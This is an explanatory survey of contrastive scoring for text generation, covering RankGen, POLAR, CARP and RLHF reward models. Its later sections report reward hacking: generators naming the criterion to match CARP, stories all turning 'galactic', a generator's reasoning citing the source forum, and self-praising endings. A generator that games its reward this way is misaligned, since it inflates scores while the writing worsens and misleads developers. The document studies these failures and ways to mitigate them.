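loss = −log( exp(pᵢ·cᵢ) / [ Σⱼ exp(pᵢ·cⱼ) + Σⱼ exp(pᵢ·gⱼ) ] )

where p is a prefix, c a true continuation and g a machine-written one. This is InfoNCE without a temperature. The sums run over a batch of 1,536 examples, all from one document. Each positive therefore competes with 1,535 passages from elsewhere in the document and 1,536 machine-written ones. Only one of these 3,071 negatives is a machine's attempt to continue the same prefix.

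As in any InfoNCE model, the optimal scoring function depends on the negatives. When the negatives are passages from the same document, a continuation scores highly if it is much more likely at that point than elsewhere in the document. When the negatives are machine-written, a continuation scores highly if it looks human-written. Neither contrast compares good human continuations with bad ones; even an author's clumsiest paragraph is the positive example for the text before it.

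### Where perplexity fails

To find out whether language models already had this ability, Krishna and colleagues gave them a prefix and two possible continuations. The language models chose the one with the lower perplexity. The table shows how often each method picked the true continuation, in per cent:

| Method | Against a random passage, Wikipedia | Against a random passage, books | Against machine-written text, average |
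|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Counting words shared with the prefix | 69.1 | 79.4 | 42.3 |
| GPT2-XL | 63.3 | 72.9 | 26.5 |
| GPT-3 | 67.0 | 77.3 | not tested |
| RankGen, same-document negatives only | 92.7 | 99.1 | 64.8 |
| RankGen, machine-written negatives only | 68.3 | 80.2 | 91.9 |
| RankGen, both, trained on books | 92.3 | 99.1 | 83.5 |
| RankGen, both, trained on all sources | 97.3 | 98.7 | 83.7 |
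| Humans | 91.0 | 94.5 | not tested |

The random passages came from the same document as the prefix. Counting shared words distinguished the true continuation from these passages better than GPT2-XL did, and slightly better than GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many parameters as GPT2-XL.

One likely reason for the language models' weakness is that they rely too much on the last few words before the continuation. Another is that they give common phrases a high probability in any context, which PMI corrects for. Krishna and colleagues tested this correction with a smaller version of GPT-2 on the task of picking the true continuation from eleven passages, where guessing would succeed 9.1% of the time. On books, average log-probability picked correctly 25.5% of the time, PMI 62.3%, and the best version of RankGen 94.4%. On Wikipedia, the figures were 12.0%, 26.3% and 84.6%.

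On books, the PMI correction, which takes only two extra lines of arithmetic, closed about half the gap between GPT-2 and the contrastively trained RankGen. This makes it more plausible that part of CARP's lead over GPT-J came from the lack of a PMI correction in GPT-J's scores. The rest of RankGen's lead can't all be due to contrastive training, because RankGen had more than three times as many parameters as this version of GPT-2.

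Against machine-written text, GPT2-XL chose the human continuation only 26.5% of the time, far worse than guessing. When GPT2-XL had written the rival text itself, it chose the human continuation 1.7% of the time on books and 4.6% on Wikipedia. The machine-written texts came from nucleus sampling, which draws each token only from the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. This excludes the unlikely words that human writers occasionally use, so the sampled text looks more probable than human writing. Judging by perplexity therefore favours machine-written text over human text, especially text written by the same model that does the judging.

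RankGen learned different skills from its two kinds of negatives, passages from the same document and machine-written text. When trained only on machine-written negatives, it was little better than word counting at rejecting a random passage. In a harder test, the task was to find the true continuation among all the passages in a book, about 2,500 on average. RankGen succeeded 48.2% of the time when trained on same-document negatives, but only 4.4% of the time when trained on machine-written ones.

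RankGen scored above people when the decoys were random passages, but below them when the decoys were harder. Krishna and colleagues built the harder set from the passages in each document that a version of RankGen had wrongly rated highest. On Wikipedia, people found the true continuation 90.5% of the time. The two book-trained versions of RankGen that had learned from same-document negatives scored 72.0% and 71.4%, and the one that had seen only machine-written negatives scored 53.5%. The scores above the human level therefore don't show that RankGen follows a text better than people do, since random passages are evidently easy to reject for reasons that have little to do with following an argument or a plot.

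Some of what RankGen learned carries over to literature. In one test, a system must find the passage of a book that a piece of literary criticism quotes. RankGen's first choice was right 6.0% of the time, although it had not trained on the task. The best earlier system without such training scored 2.9%, and a system trained on the task scored 9.4%. In choosing between a sensible and a wrong ending for five-sentence stories, RankGen scored 75.4%, compared with 71.5% for GPT2-XL and 83.2% for GPT-3. Its advantage seems to lie in long passages, where a language model relies too heavily on nearby words.

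### Choosing among twenty continuations

RankGen can also improve a language model's output. The model generates 20 continuations of a prefix, and RankGen keeps the highest-scoring one. Krishna and colleagues tried this with four generators of 345 million to 11 billion parameters, using prefixes from Wikipedia and books.

They measured the results with MAUVE, which compares a large collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones. A higher score means that the two collections are more alike. The averages were:

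| Method | MAUVE |
|---|---|
| Always take the most probable token | 15.4 |
| Keep the continuation with the lowest perplexity out of 20 | 65.2 |
| Take one ordinary nucleus sample | 77.3 |
| Keep the continuation sharing most words with the prefix out of 20 | 79.7 |
| Keep RankGen's favourite out of 20 | 83.4 |
| Use RankGen with beam search | 85.0 |

With beam search, RankGen scores the candidates every 20 tokens. The generator extends each of two drafts in ten different ways, and the search keeps the two of the 20 results that RankGen scores highest. This took 5.9 seconds per continuation in one set-up, compared with 0.8 seconds for a single sample. Nearly all the extra time went on generating text that the search then discarded.

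Choosing by perplexity gave a worse result than not choosing, which is consistent with the likelihood trap. RankGen improved the result, but counting shared words achieves about 40% of the same gain.

RankGen also helped much more on Wikipedia than on books. Averaged across the four generators, choosing the continuation RankGen scored highest raised MAUVE from 77.3 to 87.4 on Wikipedia, but only from 77.4 to 79.3 on books. The version trained only on books did better there, at 81.6. The generator that had itself been trained on books had the least room for improvement. Nucleus sampling from it already scored 92.6 on books, and RankGen raised this to 93.6. Today's generators are much better than any of these four at staying coherent for a hundred words, so RankGen would probably improve their writing less.

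### What the writers preferred

MAUVE gives higher scores to text that resembles human text, and RankGen learned to recognise some of the same resemblance, so the test with human readers matters more. Krishna and colleagues hired English teachers and writers and showed them 200 prefixes, each with two continuations in random order, one from ordinary nucleus sampling and one from beam search with RankGen. Three people judged each pair.

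The majority of judges preferred RankGen's continuation in 74.5% of pairs, and 69.8% of individual choices favored it. The preference was stronger with the smallest generator (81.0%) than with an 11-billion-parameter one (68.0%). But the judges often disagreed. All three made the same choice in 51% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.35 overall and 0.29 on books.

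The judges also explained each choice in a few sentences, and Krishna and colleagues sorted the explanations. Of the reasons for preferring RankGen, 81% concerned the relationship between the continuation and the prefix:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Closer to the topic | 37.7% |
| Better continuity or flow | 31.6% |
| Does not contradict the prefix | 6.8% |
| Closer in style | 4.7% |
| Better common sense | 8.0% |
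| Less repetitive | 4.7% |
| More grammatical, fewer contradictions within the text, or other | 6.5% |

One prefix came from a story by Elizabeth Gaskell in which a couple quarrel in dialect. In the ordinary sample, a speaker says "my love". Two judges found this continuation too modern, and one of them also said the endearment made no sense during an argument.

No category in the table covers whether a continuation was moving, funny or surprising, partly because Krishna and colleagues adapted the categories from a scheme for classifying errors. The omission is also consistent with the model's training, which rewarded a passage for belonging at its place in the text.

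The test used to select judges may have strengthened the result. Applicants had to tell the true continuation from a random passage of the same document in at least 16 of 20 pairs, and about half passed. This is a reasonable check that people read carefully, but it is also one of the tasks RankGen was trained on, so it probably selected people who notice continuity and care about it.

The blind test also compared a continuation chosen from many samples with a single sample. It didn't include continuations chosen by word counting or PMI, which take less compute, so nobody knows how often the judges would have preferred RankGen to those methods.

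### Did the same generator write both?

RankGen's machine-written negatives separate people from machines. POLAR, short for Policy Discriminative Learning, separates machines from one another. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, assembled 184 text generators, or policies, including 78 snapshots of a single model at different stages of its training. They then produced examples in four steps:

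1. Take the opening of a text from an ordinary training collection.
2. Pick two policies at random.
3. Have one policy write two continuations, a₁ and a₂.
4. Have the other policy write one continuation, b.

The reward model reads the opening x, a reference text and a candidate together, and returns one number. With a₁ as the reference, the loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, a₁, a₂) − r(x, a₁, b) )

This is the Bradley–Terry loss, except that the chosen text is the one that shares an author with the reference, whether or not anyone would prefer it.

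To see what such a model learns, suppose only two policies write endings for the clock story. One ends it with restraint 90% of the time and with tears 10% of the time. The other ends it with restraint 30% of the time and with tears 70% of the time. The model's score can depend only on which kind of ending the story has.

If the reference is restrained, there is a 75% chance that the first policy wrote it. Another ending by the policy that wrote the reference will then be restrained with probability 0.75, and an ending by the other policy with probability 0.45. The best score for a restrained candidate, leaving out any constant, is log(0.75/0.45), or 0.51. For a tearful candidate it is log(0.25/0.55), or −0.79. If the reference is tearful, the same calculation gives −0.79 for the restrained candidate and 1.27 for the tearful one. The order reverses, so the standard this model applies comes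 from the reference.

Dou and colleagues intended this. They argue that for any criterion people might use, an opposite criterion would reverse the ranking, so a reward model should begin with training that favours neither. They justify using the result as a reward by starting from the formula behind DPO, in which the reward is the log-ratio of the ideal policy to the initial one. A model that can measure how close a text is to the ideal policy's writing should therefore be able to guide a generator towards it. The formula makes this plausible but doesn't prove that recognising a common author gives the right reward.

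The training needs no ratings, but it takes a lot of computation. Dou and colleagues trained versions with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters, starting from existing language models. Training the larger one took about 3.6 trillion tokens of generated text and 175 hours on 912 graphics processors.

They also trained five smaller models, from 50 million to 1 billion parameters, to see how performance changes with size. The loss on new examples closely followed

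L = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425)

where N is the number of parameters. By this formula, a model ten times the size has a loss about 9% lower. At 1 billion parameters the formula gives 0.37, while guessing would give 0.69. A similar formula relates the loss to the amount of computation. These scaling laws are good evidence that larger models get steadily better at telling policies apart, but the loss doesn't measure how well they predict what people like.

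### Adding human rankings

To teach POLAR what people like, Dou and colleagues fine-tuned it on 150,000 prompts. Each prompt had three answers, which annotators ranked. The best answer became the reference, and the model learned to score the second-best above the worst:

loss = −log σ( r(x, best, second) − r(x, best, worst) )

This stage took half an hour on 16 processors. Dou and colleagues present 150,000 as a small number of labels, but it is more than the 80,000 pairs on which they say the two Skywork reward models in their study were trained. However, a table in the same paper gives 40 million for one of those models.

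The main test used 3,162 questions from the RMB benchmark, which supplies several ranked answers to each. POLAR received the top-ranked answer as its reference and was tested on whether it preferred the second-ranked answer to the third-ranked one. The 7-billion-parameter version did so 76.3% of the time. On average it beat WorldPM-72B, a reward model about ten times its size, by 5.8 points. WorldPM had learned from 15 million pairs of posts on public forums and then from UltraFeedback.

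The smaller Skywork-Reward-27B came closer, scoring 72.4%, 3.9 points behind POLAR. The differences were largest in a few categories, including creative writing, where both versions of POLAR scored 85.5%, while Skywork-Reward-27B scored 56.6% without a reference and 60.5% with one.

### How much does the reference do?

POLAR was given the best answer before it scored the other two, which helps a lot. A reader's favourite ending to the clock story shows a lot about what that reader wants, such as a quiet tone or a short last sentence. To score the remaining endings, a model might only need to find the one most like the favourite.

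The most informative check comes from the versions that Dou and colleagues trained on the same human rankings with parts of the method removed. Their pairwise accuracy in per cent was:

| Version | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full POLAR | 74.0 | 76.3 |
| No training on policies | 72.6 | 76.5 |
| No training on policies and no reference | 63.3 | 70.8 |

At 7 billion parameters, training on policies did not change the score on this test, while using a reference added 5.7 points, almost exactly POLAR's lead over WorldPM. The lead therefore shows that a model trained to use a reference can beat a much larger one that works without it, but it is not evidence that learning to recognise policies makes a model a better judge. At 1.8 billion parameters, training on policies added 1.4 points and the reference added 9.3.

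Dou and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by giving the rival models the reference too, in the prompt. This lowered Skywork-Reward-27B from 72.4% to 70.6%, and another rival from 66.7% to 64.5%. But nobody had trained these models to use a reference. The prompt also asked for "your own unique response", which could have led them to score an answer lower for resembling the reference, when the test rewards that resemblance.

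Another control replaced the reward model with one of OpenAI's embedding models and chose the answer whose embedding was more similar to the reference's. It averaged 65.5%, well below POLAR's average, so POLAR's success doesn't come only from finding similar text.

In creative writing, however, the similarity method scored 78.1% without any training on preferences, much closer to POLAR than to the rival reward models. For this kind of text, the best answer and a general measure of similarity were enough to get most of POLAR's advantage. The category was also small, and nearly all the percentages reported for it are multiples of 1/76, which suggests 76 questions. If so, the 7-billion-parameter model without training on policies beat the one with such training by a single question.

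POLAR's need for a reference also limits what it can do. A developer who wants the best of 64 new drafts has no top-ranked draft to use as the reference, so a person or a stronger model must write one. The choice of reference then matters a great deal, because many good texts may not resemble it.

One of Dou and colleagues' examples asks for a witty one-sentence summary of the science-fiction novel *Dune*. POLAR gave an exact copy of the reference 0.5, a different joke that suited the book equally well −6.9, and a near-copy that replaced the giant sandworms with dark wizards −7.7. It ranked the last two correctly, but it scored the good new joke much closer to the factual error than to the copy. A story writer would want a fresh idea to score higher than that. Dou and colleagues suggest using several references for open-ended tasks, which should help if the references differ enough.

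### What training on policies adds

The training on policies did make a difference when Dou and colleagues used POLAR to train text generators. They collected 1.25 million prompts and had one of four strong models, such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1, write a reference answer to each. A generator then answered the prompts and received POLAR's scores as its reward. They repeated this with four open generators and tested the results on 20 benchmarks of conversation, instruction-following, code, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. The average scores were:

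| Generator | Before | Trained with WorldPM-72B | Trained with POLAR-1.8B | Trained with POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.5 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.4 | 49.6 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 58.8 | 60.4 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.5 | 67.2 | 68.6 | 70.5 |

POLAR's references came from stronger models, so the generators might have learned just by copying them. Dou and colleagues tested this by training three of the generators to imitate the same references directly. InternLM3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored slightly lower than before, and Qwen2.5-32B gained only 1.3 points. Copying good answers was therefore not enough to explain what the generators had learned, at least with this simple form of imitation.

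They also repeated the training of InternLM3-8B with the reduced reward models. With the 7-billion-parameter reward models, InternLM3-8B averaged 63.2 for full POLAR, 60.8 without training on policies, and 59.7 without the reference as well. Training on policies therefore added 2.4 points and the reference about 1.0, whereas the reference had mattered more in the preference test. The smaller reward models showed the same pattern, with 3.2 points from training on policies and 1.9 from the reference.

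Dou and colleagues conclude that the preference test does not measure something a reward model needs. The missing factor is likely exposure to varied writing. As a generator trains, it soon produces answers unlike those the annotators ranked. A reward model trained to compare the output of 184 policies may score such answers more accurately. This explanation is a guess, and the comparison covers only one generator. None of the 20 benchmarks is devoted to fiction, so the gain may not carry over to stories.

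### Learning the author instead of the quality

Texts from different sources differ in many ways at once, and a model trained with a contrastive loss can use any of these differences. If the human texts in a dataset are shorter than the machine-written ones, the model can reduce its loss by preferring short texts.

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with image captions. They trained a small scoring layer on top of a frozen large vision-language model. The positives were captions from the web, and the negatives came from several sources.

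When the negatives were captions of other images, the scorer reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse on a benchmark of human preferences than it had before training. According to Li and colleagues, the training had made it more inclined to judge texts by their length and style. Even without that tendency, a scorer trained on captions of other images mainly learns to match the topic, which doesn't help it choose between two captions that both describe the right image.

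The scorer did even worse when the negatives were machine-written captions of the same image, agreeing with the benchmark only 36% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Given several captions, it picked ones that mentioned more objects missing from the picture. The human and machine captions also differed in author, length and style, and the scorer had apparently learned those differences instead of accuracy.

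The method that worked was changing one fact in a human-written caption. "Two brown horses beside a red fence" became "two brown horses beside a blue fence", so the author and style stayed the same and the length hardly changed. The largest scorer trained this way reached 72.4% on another benchmark, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o, a general model from 2024. On a third benchmark, however, the scorer reached 59.9%, while the unchanged vision-language model reached 64.6% by writing its own verdicts, so the scorer is not generally a better judge than a large model.

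These results cast some doubt on RankGen's machine-written negatives. Training on these negatives alone raised MAUVE from 77.3 to 80.2, but MAUVE measures closeness to human writing, so a model that had learned only the surface marks of human authorship could raise it too. The human test used a version trained on both kinds of negatives, and most of the judges' reasons concerned fit with the prefix, which the negatives taken from the same document should teach.

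The surface features that distinguish machine-written text also change once a generator trains against them. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) uses a classifier to tell human answers from a generator's, and rewards the generator for answers that look human. A generator that used to begin every answer with the same phrase will soon stop, and the absence of that phrase will no longer identify human writing. The method therefore keeps retraining the classifier on the generator's recent answers.

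Editing a single detail is a harder method to use on stories than on captions. Changing the colour of the fence makes a caption false, but changing the colour of the dead father's clock leaves the tea ending as good as before. Deleting the ten minutes would do more damage because the ending depends on them, and somebody has to know this before choosing which words to change.

### Where human labels are still needed

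Dou and colleagues also tested the smaller POLAR before training it on any human rankings. It picked the second-ranked answer 66.3% of the time, about as often as the similarity method. Training on the rankings raised this to 74.0% overall, and from 64.5% to 85.5% in creative writing. The 66.3% still depended partly on human judgement, because people's rankings determined which answer served as the reference.

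Human labels are easier to replace when a program can check the result. Li and colleagues had their generator write several captions for each picture and used software to find the ones that mentioned objects that weren't in it. They built new pairs of good and bad texts from these captions and from answers to questions that software could also mark. When a scorer trained on these pairs chose the captions, the rate of invented objects was 5.1 points lower than in the generator's usual output. However, the scorer's accuracy on a preference benchmark was 61.5%, against 66.9% for a scorer of the same kind trained on edited captions. The labels were free and suited the task, but only because software can compare a caption with the objects in a photograph.

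No such check exists for the endings of the clock story. RankGen's training could help a developer reject the line about the fox, which belongs to another story. POLAR could find more endings like the tea ending once someone had chosen it as the reference. But a person could have written either the tea ending or the tearful one, and both follow from the story, so their origin gives no reason to prefer one. A developer with a limited budget for human labels would do best to spend it on choices between texts that already fit, like these two.

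## What happens when a text generator is trained on a contrastive score?

A preference model that ranks finished drafts scores only the texts it is given. A generator trained on those scores learns to produce texts that score highly, including texts that the model overrates. At first this usually brings the writing closer to what the developer wanted, but with more training the score can keep rising while the writing gets worse. Researchers have seen this with both CARP and reward models trained on readers' choices.

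### Generate, score, update

Castricato and colleagues trained story generators on CARP's scores in 2022. They started from a version of GPT-2 with about 750 million parameters and fine-tuned it on ROCStories, a collection of 100,000 five-sentence stories about everyday events. They then used reinforcement learning, which repeats a short cycle:

1. Give the generator the first five tokens of a story it has not seen.
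2. Let it write a continuation of up to 60 tokens.
3. Score the continuation with CARP against one criterion, such as fighting.
4. Subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.
5. Adjust the generator so that continuations with a better result than expected become more probable, and those with a worse result less probable.

The penalty, which is also the one used to derive DPO, is a weight β times the log-ratio of the text's current probability to its probability under the starting model. Suppose β is 0.2 and the generator produces two endings to the clock story. The first scores 3.0, but its probability has risen so much that the log-ratio is 10, so the penalty is 2.0 and the score after the penalty is 1.0. The second scores 2.0 and is exactly as probable as before, so it has no penalty and stays at 2.0. If the expected score after the penalty is 1.5, the update makes the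 second ending more probable and the first less probable.

Castricato and colleagues updated GPT-2 with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that limits how far one step can change a token's probability. They adjusted only the last two layers. Each criterion needed its own generator, but training one took only about an hour on a single graphics processor.

The penalty may not have restrained the generators much. The published settings for one generator include a drift target of 50, where drift is apparently the log-ratio summed over the whole continuation. Software of this kind usually weakens the penalty while the drift is below its target. By comparison, picking the best of 64 drafts gives an average drift of at most 3.2. With a target of 50, the trained generator can write texts that the starting model would almost never write.

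### Flat scores and easy tricks

Plain CARP was an unreliable reward. On some criteria the generator learned nothing, and on others it exploited the score until its output collapsed.

Castricato and colleagues blame the first problem on CARP's many middling scores, which made it hard for PPO to distinguish good continuations from bad ones. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) later proved more generally that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to all the texts a generator is likely to write, however accurately it ranks them. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly but by tiny margins can therefore be worse for training than one that makes mistakes. The minimum time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes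 this minimum ten times longer.

Variance alone is easy to increase, since multiplying every score by ten makes the variance a hundred times larger. But if two continuations' CARP scores differ mainly because of wording, multiplying the scores magnifies that difference too.

The variance in scores also depends on the generator. A generator trained on short stories about everyday life may write 64 continuations without a single plot twist. If the criterion is a plot twist, all 64 will probably get similar low scores, so training has no clearly better continuation to reinforce. This may be why the generator learned nothing from CARP on some criteria, although Castricato and colleagues did not test this explanation.

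Exploitation is a different problem, and some of it would occur even with a perfect CARP. Its score would be the PMI of the story and the critique. The critique stays fixed during training, so its general probability is constant, and the highest-scoring story is the one most likely to lead critics to write that critique. If the critique is about fighting, that story may contain nothing but fighting.

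The real CARP was also trained on passages that people wrote and submitted for criticism, so nothing in its training corrected the scores it gave to the jumbled or repetitive text that a generator might produce.

The sample stories in the paper's appendix suggest how the generator exploited the score. Of ten stories meant to have a good main character, four feature a homeless man and a fifth mentions a homeless shelter. Two of the stories meant to have an evil character open with a statement that the story is about an evil man or an evil clown. Naming the criterion makes it easy to match a critique but is a poor way to portray an evil character. In early experiments, the model also often confused extreme violence with humour.

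CLIP, the image model CARP was based on, has a similar weakness. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) trained a captioning model on CLIP's scores, and the captions often became ungrammatical, with repeated words, because a caption can match its picture without being grammatical. To fix this, the paper trained an addition to CLIP's text encoder to distinguish good captions from copies with words repeated, removed or shuffled, and added a grammar score to the captioning model's reward.

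### Six topics instead of any critique

Castricato and colleagues repaired CARP by restricting it to a fixed set of topics. The repaired version, CARP CoOp, is therefore less flexible than the original, which accepts any critique as a criterion.

To find the topics, they read samples from the 91 clusters of critiques, discarded clusters with no clear subject, and merged those that shared a subject. They then picked six well-separated clusters from the remainder: family, music, accidents, religion, imagery and fighting.

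They then used CARP to label its own training data. They took the average vector of each cluster as its centre and gave each passage the topic whose centre was closest to its critique. They left out critiques that were not close enough to any centre. About 1,000 examples per topic were enough, but every topic needed the same number, because otherwise the model favoured the common topics and gave weak signals for the rare ones.

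The last part of the repair was a technique from image recognition called Context Optimization, or CoOp. CARP's encoder receives a written critique as a series of vectors, one for each token. CoOp replaces these with vectors that training can adjust freely, some shared by all topics and one specific to each. The trained vectors do not correspond to any sentence, but they can represent a topic better than wording that somebody has to guess.

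The repaired model turns its scores for the six topics into probabilities with a softmax, and the generator's reward is the logarithm of the desired topic's probability. Suppose, for example, that plain CARP gives two continuations similarities of 0.31 and 0.28 with a critique about fighting. If the repaired model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for that topic, their rewards are −0.22 and −1.61. The gap between them grows from 0.03 to 1.39, which gives PPO a much stronger signal to learn from.

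This stronger signal contains little new information about what readers think, because the labels came from CARP's own vectors and people only chose and named the topics. The softmax also has no option for "none of these", so it divides all the probability among the six topics even when the text is a jumble of words, and one topic may get a high share by accident.

Castricato and colleagues built a second version for the main character's moral alignment (good, neutral or evil). The story critiques did not cover this, so they used *Moral Stories*, a collection of 12,000 short narratives about moral and immoral actions. GPT-J wrote new passages based on material from the collection and then labelled them, producing 17,157 examples. Again, about 1,000 per label were enough.

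### Could readers recognise the criterion?

Castricato and colleagues recruited 25 people online and showed each one 44 short passages. For each passage, the participants chose the best-fitting topic or moral alignment from a list. An answer counted as correct if it matched the criterion the generator had been given.

The passages came from four systems. Two were GPT-2 trained on plain CARP and GPT-2 trained on the repaired version. GeDi steers GPT-2 word by word with the help of a second model. GPT-NeoX-20B, a general language model with 20 billion parameters, received the criterion and an opening sentence in its prompt. The table shows the share of correct answers, and in brackets how far each system got from guessing (0%) to perfect recognition (100%):

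| System | Topic | Moral alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.167 (0%) | 0.333 (0%) |
| GeDi | 0.371 (25%) | 0.561 (34%) |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, prompted | 0.489 (39%) | 0.460 (19%) |
| GPT-2 trained on plain CARP | 0.533 (44%) | 0.506 (26%) |
| GPT-2 trained on repaired CARP | 0.615 (54%) | 0.675 (51%) |

Guessing would be right one time in six for topics and one time in three for moral alignment, so the repaired version's scores of 0.615 and 0.675, respectively, are about equally good. GPT-NeoX-20B was not much better than guessing on moral alignment.

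The study collected 1,100 judgements. If they were evenly spread, each rate in the topic column is based on about 180 judgements, and each rate in the other column on about 90. With 180 judgements each, plain CARP's 4-point lead over GPT-NeoX-20B could easily be due to chance. Even the repaired version's 8-point lead over plain CARP would arise about one time in nine if the two were equally good. The repaired version's 13-point lead over GPT-NeoX-20B is much harder to explain by chance.

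On moral alignment, the repair brought a larger gain, from 0.506 to 0.675. But the repaired version was trained on labelled examples of good and evil characters, and plain CARP was not. GeDi is a fairer comparison because it was trained on the same labelled data. It scored 0.561, so the labels probably account for part of the gain.

### Did it beat a model twenty times larger?

Castricato and colleagues conclude that their generator outperformed a model more than 20 times its size. This is true of the task they set, which was to write passages whose criterion people could recognise, but they did not ask participants which passage they liked better.

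A passage can be easy to recognise and still be bad. In a sample written for imagery, a creature's glow is "putrefying everything around it to a damnable criseness". Readers would easily recognise this as imagery, even though "criseness" isn't a word. The repaired version's eight printed stories about fighting are also very alike. Somebody throws a punch in five of them and swings an axe or a bat in the other three. This repetition makes the stories easier to recognise as being about fighting, though it would count against a writer.

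GPT-NeoX-20B was also at a disadvantage because it was guided only by a prompt and had no training in following instructions. Some of its samples drift away from storytelling, and one turns into a multiple-choice exercise about the protagonist's attitude after a few lines. The smaller model it was compared with was actually nine separate generators, each trained for thousands of steps on a single topic or moral alignment. To measure the effect of size, Castricato and colleagues would have had to train GPT-NeoX-20B on the same scores. Using CARP to select among several GPT-NeoX-20B drafts would have been a control that required less compute.

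The choice of topics favoured the repaired version too. Castricato and colleagues picked the six because they were easy to tell apart, and describe the results as an upper bound "of sorts". They expect that the repair would have changed CARP very little if they had used all 91 clusters. Even so, readers recognised religion, one of the six, more often in GPT-NeoX-20B's passages than in the repaired version's. The caption to the topic results also mentions romance and horror, on which the repaired version was not tested. If the other systems' averages include these two topics, they aren't quite comparable with the repaired version's.

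The results still support a narrower but useful finding that, in 2022, training a small generator for one well-defined topic could make it keep to that topic more reliably than a much larger model given only a prompt.

### A contrastive term in an ordinary reward model

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, added a contrastive term to a reward model that, unlike CARP, learned from human choices. They had noticed that the model's internal representations of chosen and rejected answers overlapped heavily, and hoped that the extra term would separate them. The total loss was

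loss = Bradley–Terry loss + β × contrastive loss

where β is now the weight of the contrastive term. In the version that worked best, this term came from a method called SimCSE. The reward model reads each text twice, with a different 5% of its internal signals switched off each time. The two resulting vectors form a positive pair, and the vectors of other texts in the batch are the negatives. The loss is InfoNCE. This contrast needs no human labels, and it does not indicate which text is better.

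Wang and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using a public dataset of about 170,000 human choices between chatbot answers. They trained the generators without any penalty for drift so that the effect would be clear. With the contrastive term, the reward rose more steadily during PPO. When GPT-4 compared the chatbots' answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, the chatbots trained with the contrastive term did slightly better.

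The steadier training may not be due to the contrast alone. The reward models with the contrastive term used batches of 16, rather than the 32 used for the others in the study, and their ordinary loss also covered the altered readings of each text. In the same study, correcting or softening labels that were probably wrong also made PPO steadier without a contrastive term. Wang and colleagues describe their evaluation as incomplete.

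A steady rise in reward doesn't rule out exploitation, because reward can also rise steadily when a generator has found a reliable way to raise its score without improving its text.

### Every story becomes galactic

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) shows such a curve for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a much more capable generator than GPT-2, trained with LitBench's reward model. That reward model learned from readers' votes with the Bradley–Terry loss, so its score is contrastive in the sense that matters most for preference.

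At each of 200 steps, the generator wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts, and the update favoured stories that scored above the average for their prompt. Baldo and colleagues periodically tested the generator on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a benchmark on which another language model marks stories against 22 criteria. The reward model's score rose throughout, but the benchmark score peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

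A reward model that scores one story at a time can't detect this kind of repetition, which is noticeable only when somebody reads many stories together. A single galactic story may be good, and the readers who voted on Reddit may have liked a few like it.

The generator's private reasoning also changed, although the reward model never received it. The share of reasoning texts that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%.

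Baldo and colleagues then tried to catch such habits during training. Every five steps, a large language model read 32 recent stories with their scores and looked for faults that seemed to raise the reward model's scores. It could add one fault at a time to a list, and a smaller model checked every new story against the list. Each fault found lowered the story's score by 0.5 points. In 200 steps the list gained 15 faults, including sentimental epilogues, plots that grow to a cosmic scale, and excessive length. The last is surprising, because Fein and colleagues had removed pairs from LitBench until length favoured neither story.

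| Training | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward model's score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The generator with the lower reward wrote better stories by this benchmark, though no human readers compared them. The size of its lead is less certain because the model that graded the stories also wrote the penalties. In a parallel experiment on counselling conversations, two other models also graded the results, and their grades showed the same pattern.

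Other work on story generators has found similar behavior. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a generator trained on a scalar reward model ended its answers with long explanations and praise of its own writing. These additions averaged 417 in length, compared with 58 for a generator trained with a judge that writes out a comparison of two texts. The training method also differed, which may explain part of the gap. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) reports that its generator repeated itself in different words and used sophisticated-sounding terms that added nothing.

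Commercial chatbots have had the same problem. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to a reward for a playful, "nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures. The habit then spread to answers without that personality. The case shows that a small bias in a score can have wide effects, but it isn't evidence against contrastive scores in particular, because OpenAI doesn't explain how it built the reward.

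### Which contrasts make a score harder to exploit?

The galactic stories show that a contrastive loss doesn't by itself prevent a generator from exploiting the score. Adding comparisons in which the generator's likely exploits fail can help.

One such method, *RRM* (2024), is related to CARP's in-batch negatives. *RRM* observes that an ordinary reward model can't tell whether a text won because it suited its prompt or because it had some feature that would score well for any prompt. It therefore builds additional training comparisons from existing answers. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), which found the approach effective, says these comparisons pair answers to one prompt with random answers to other prompts.

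Suppose a popular space story appears as a negative for the clock prompt. The model must score it below an ending that fits the clock, so the word "galactic" can no longer produce a high score on every prompt. But negatives from other prompts also stop the score from reflecting how popular a text is in general, so the original pairs of chosen and rejected texts must stay in the training data.

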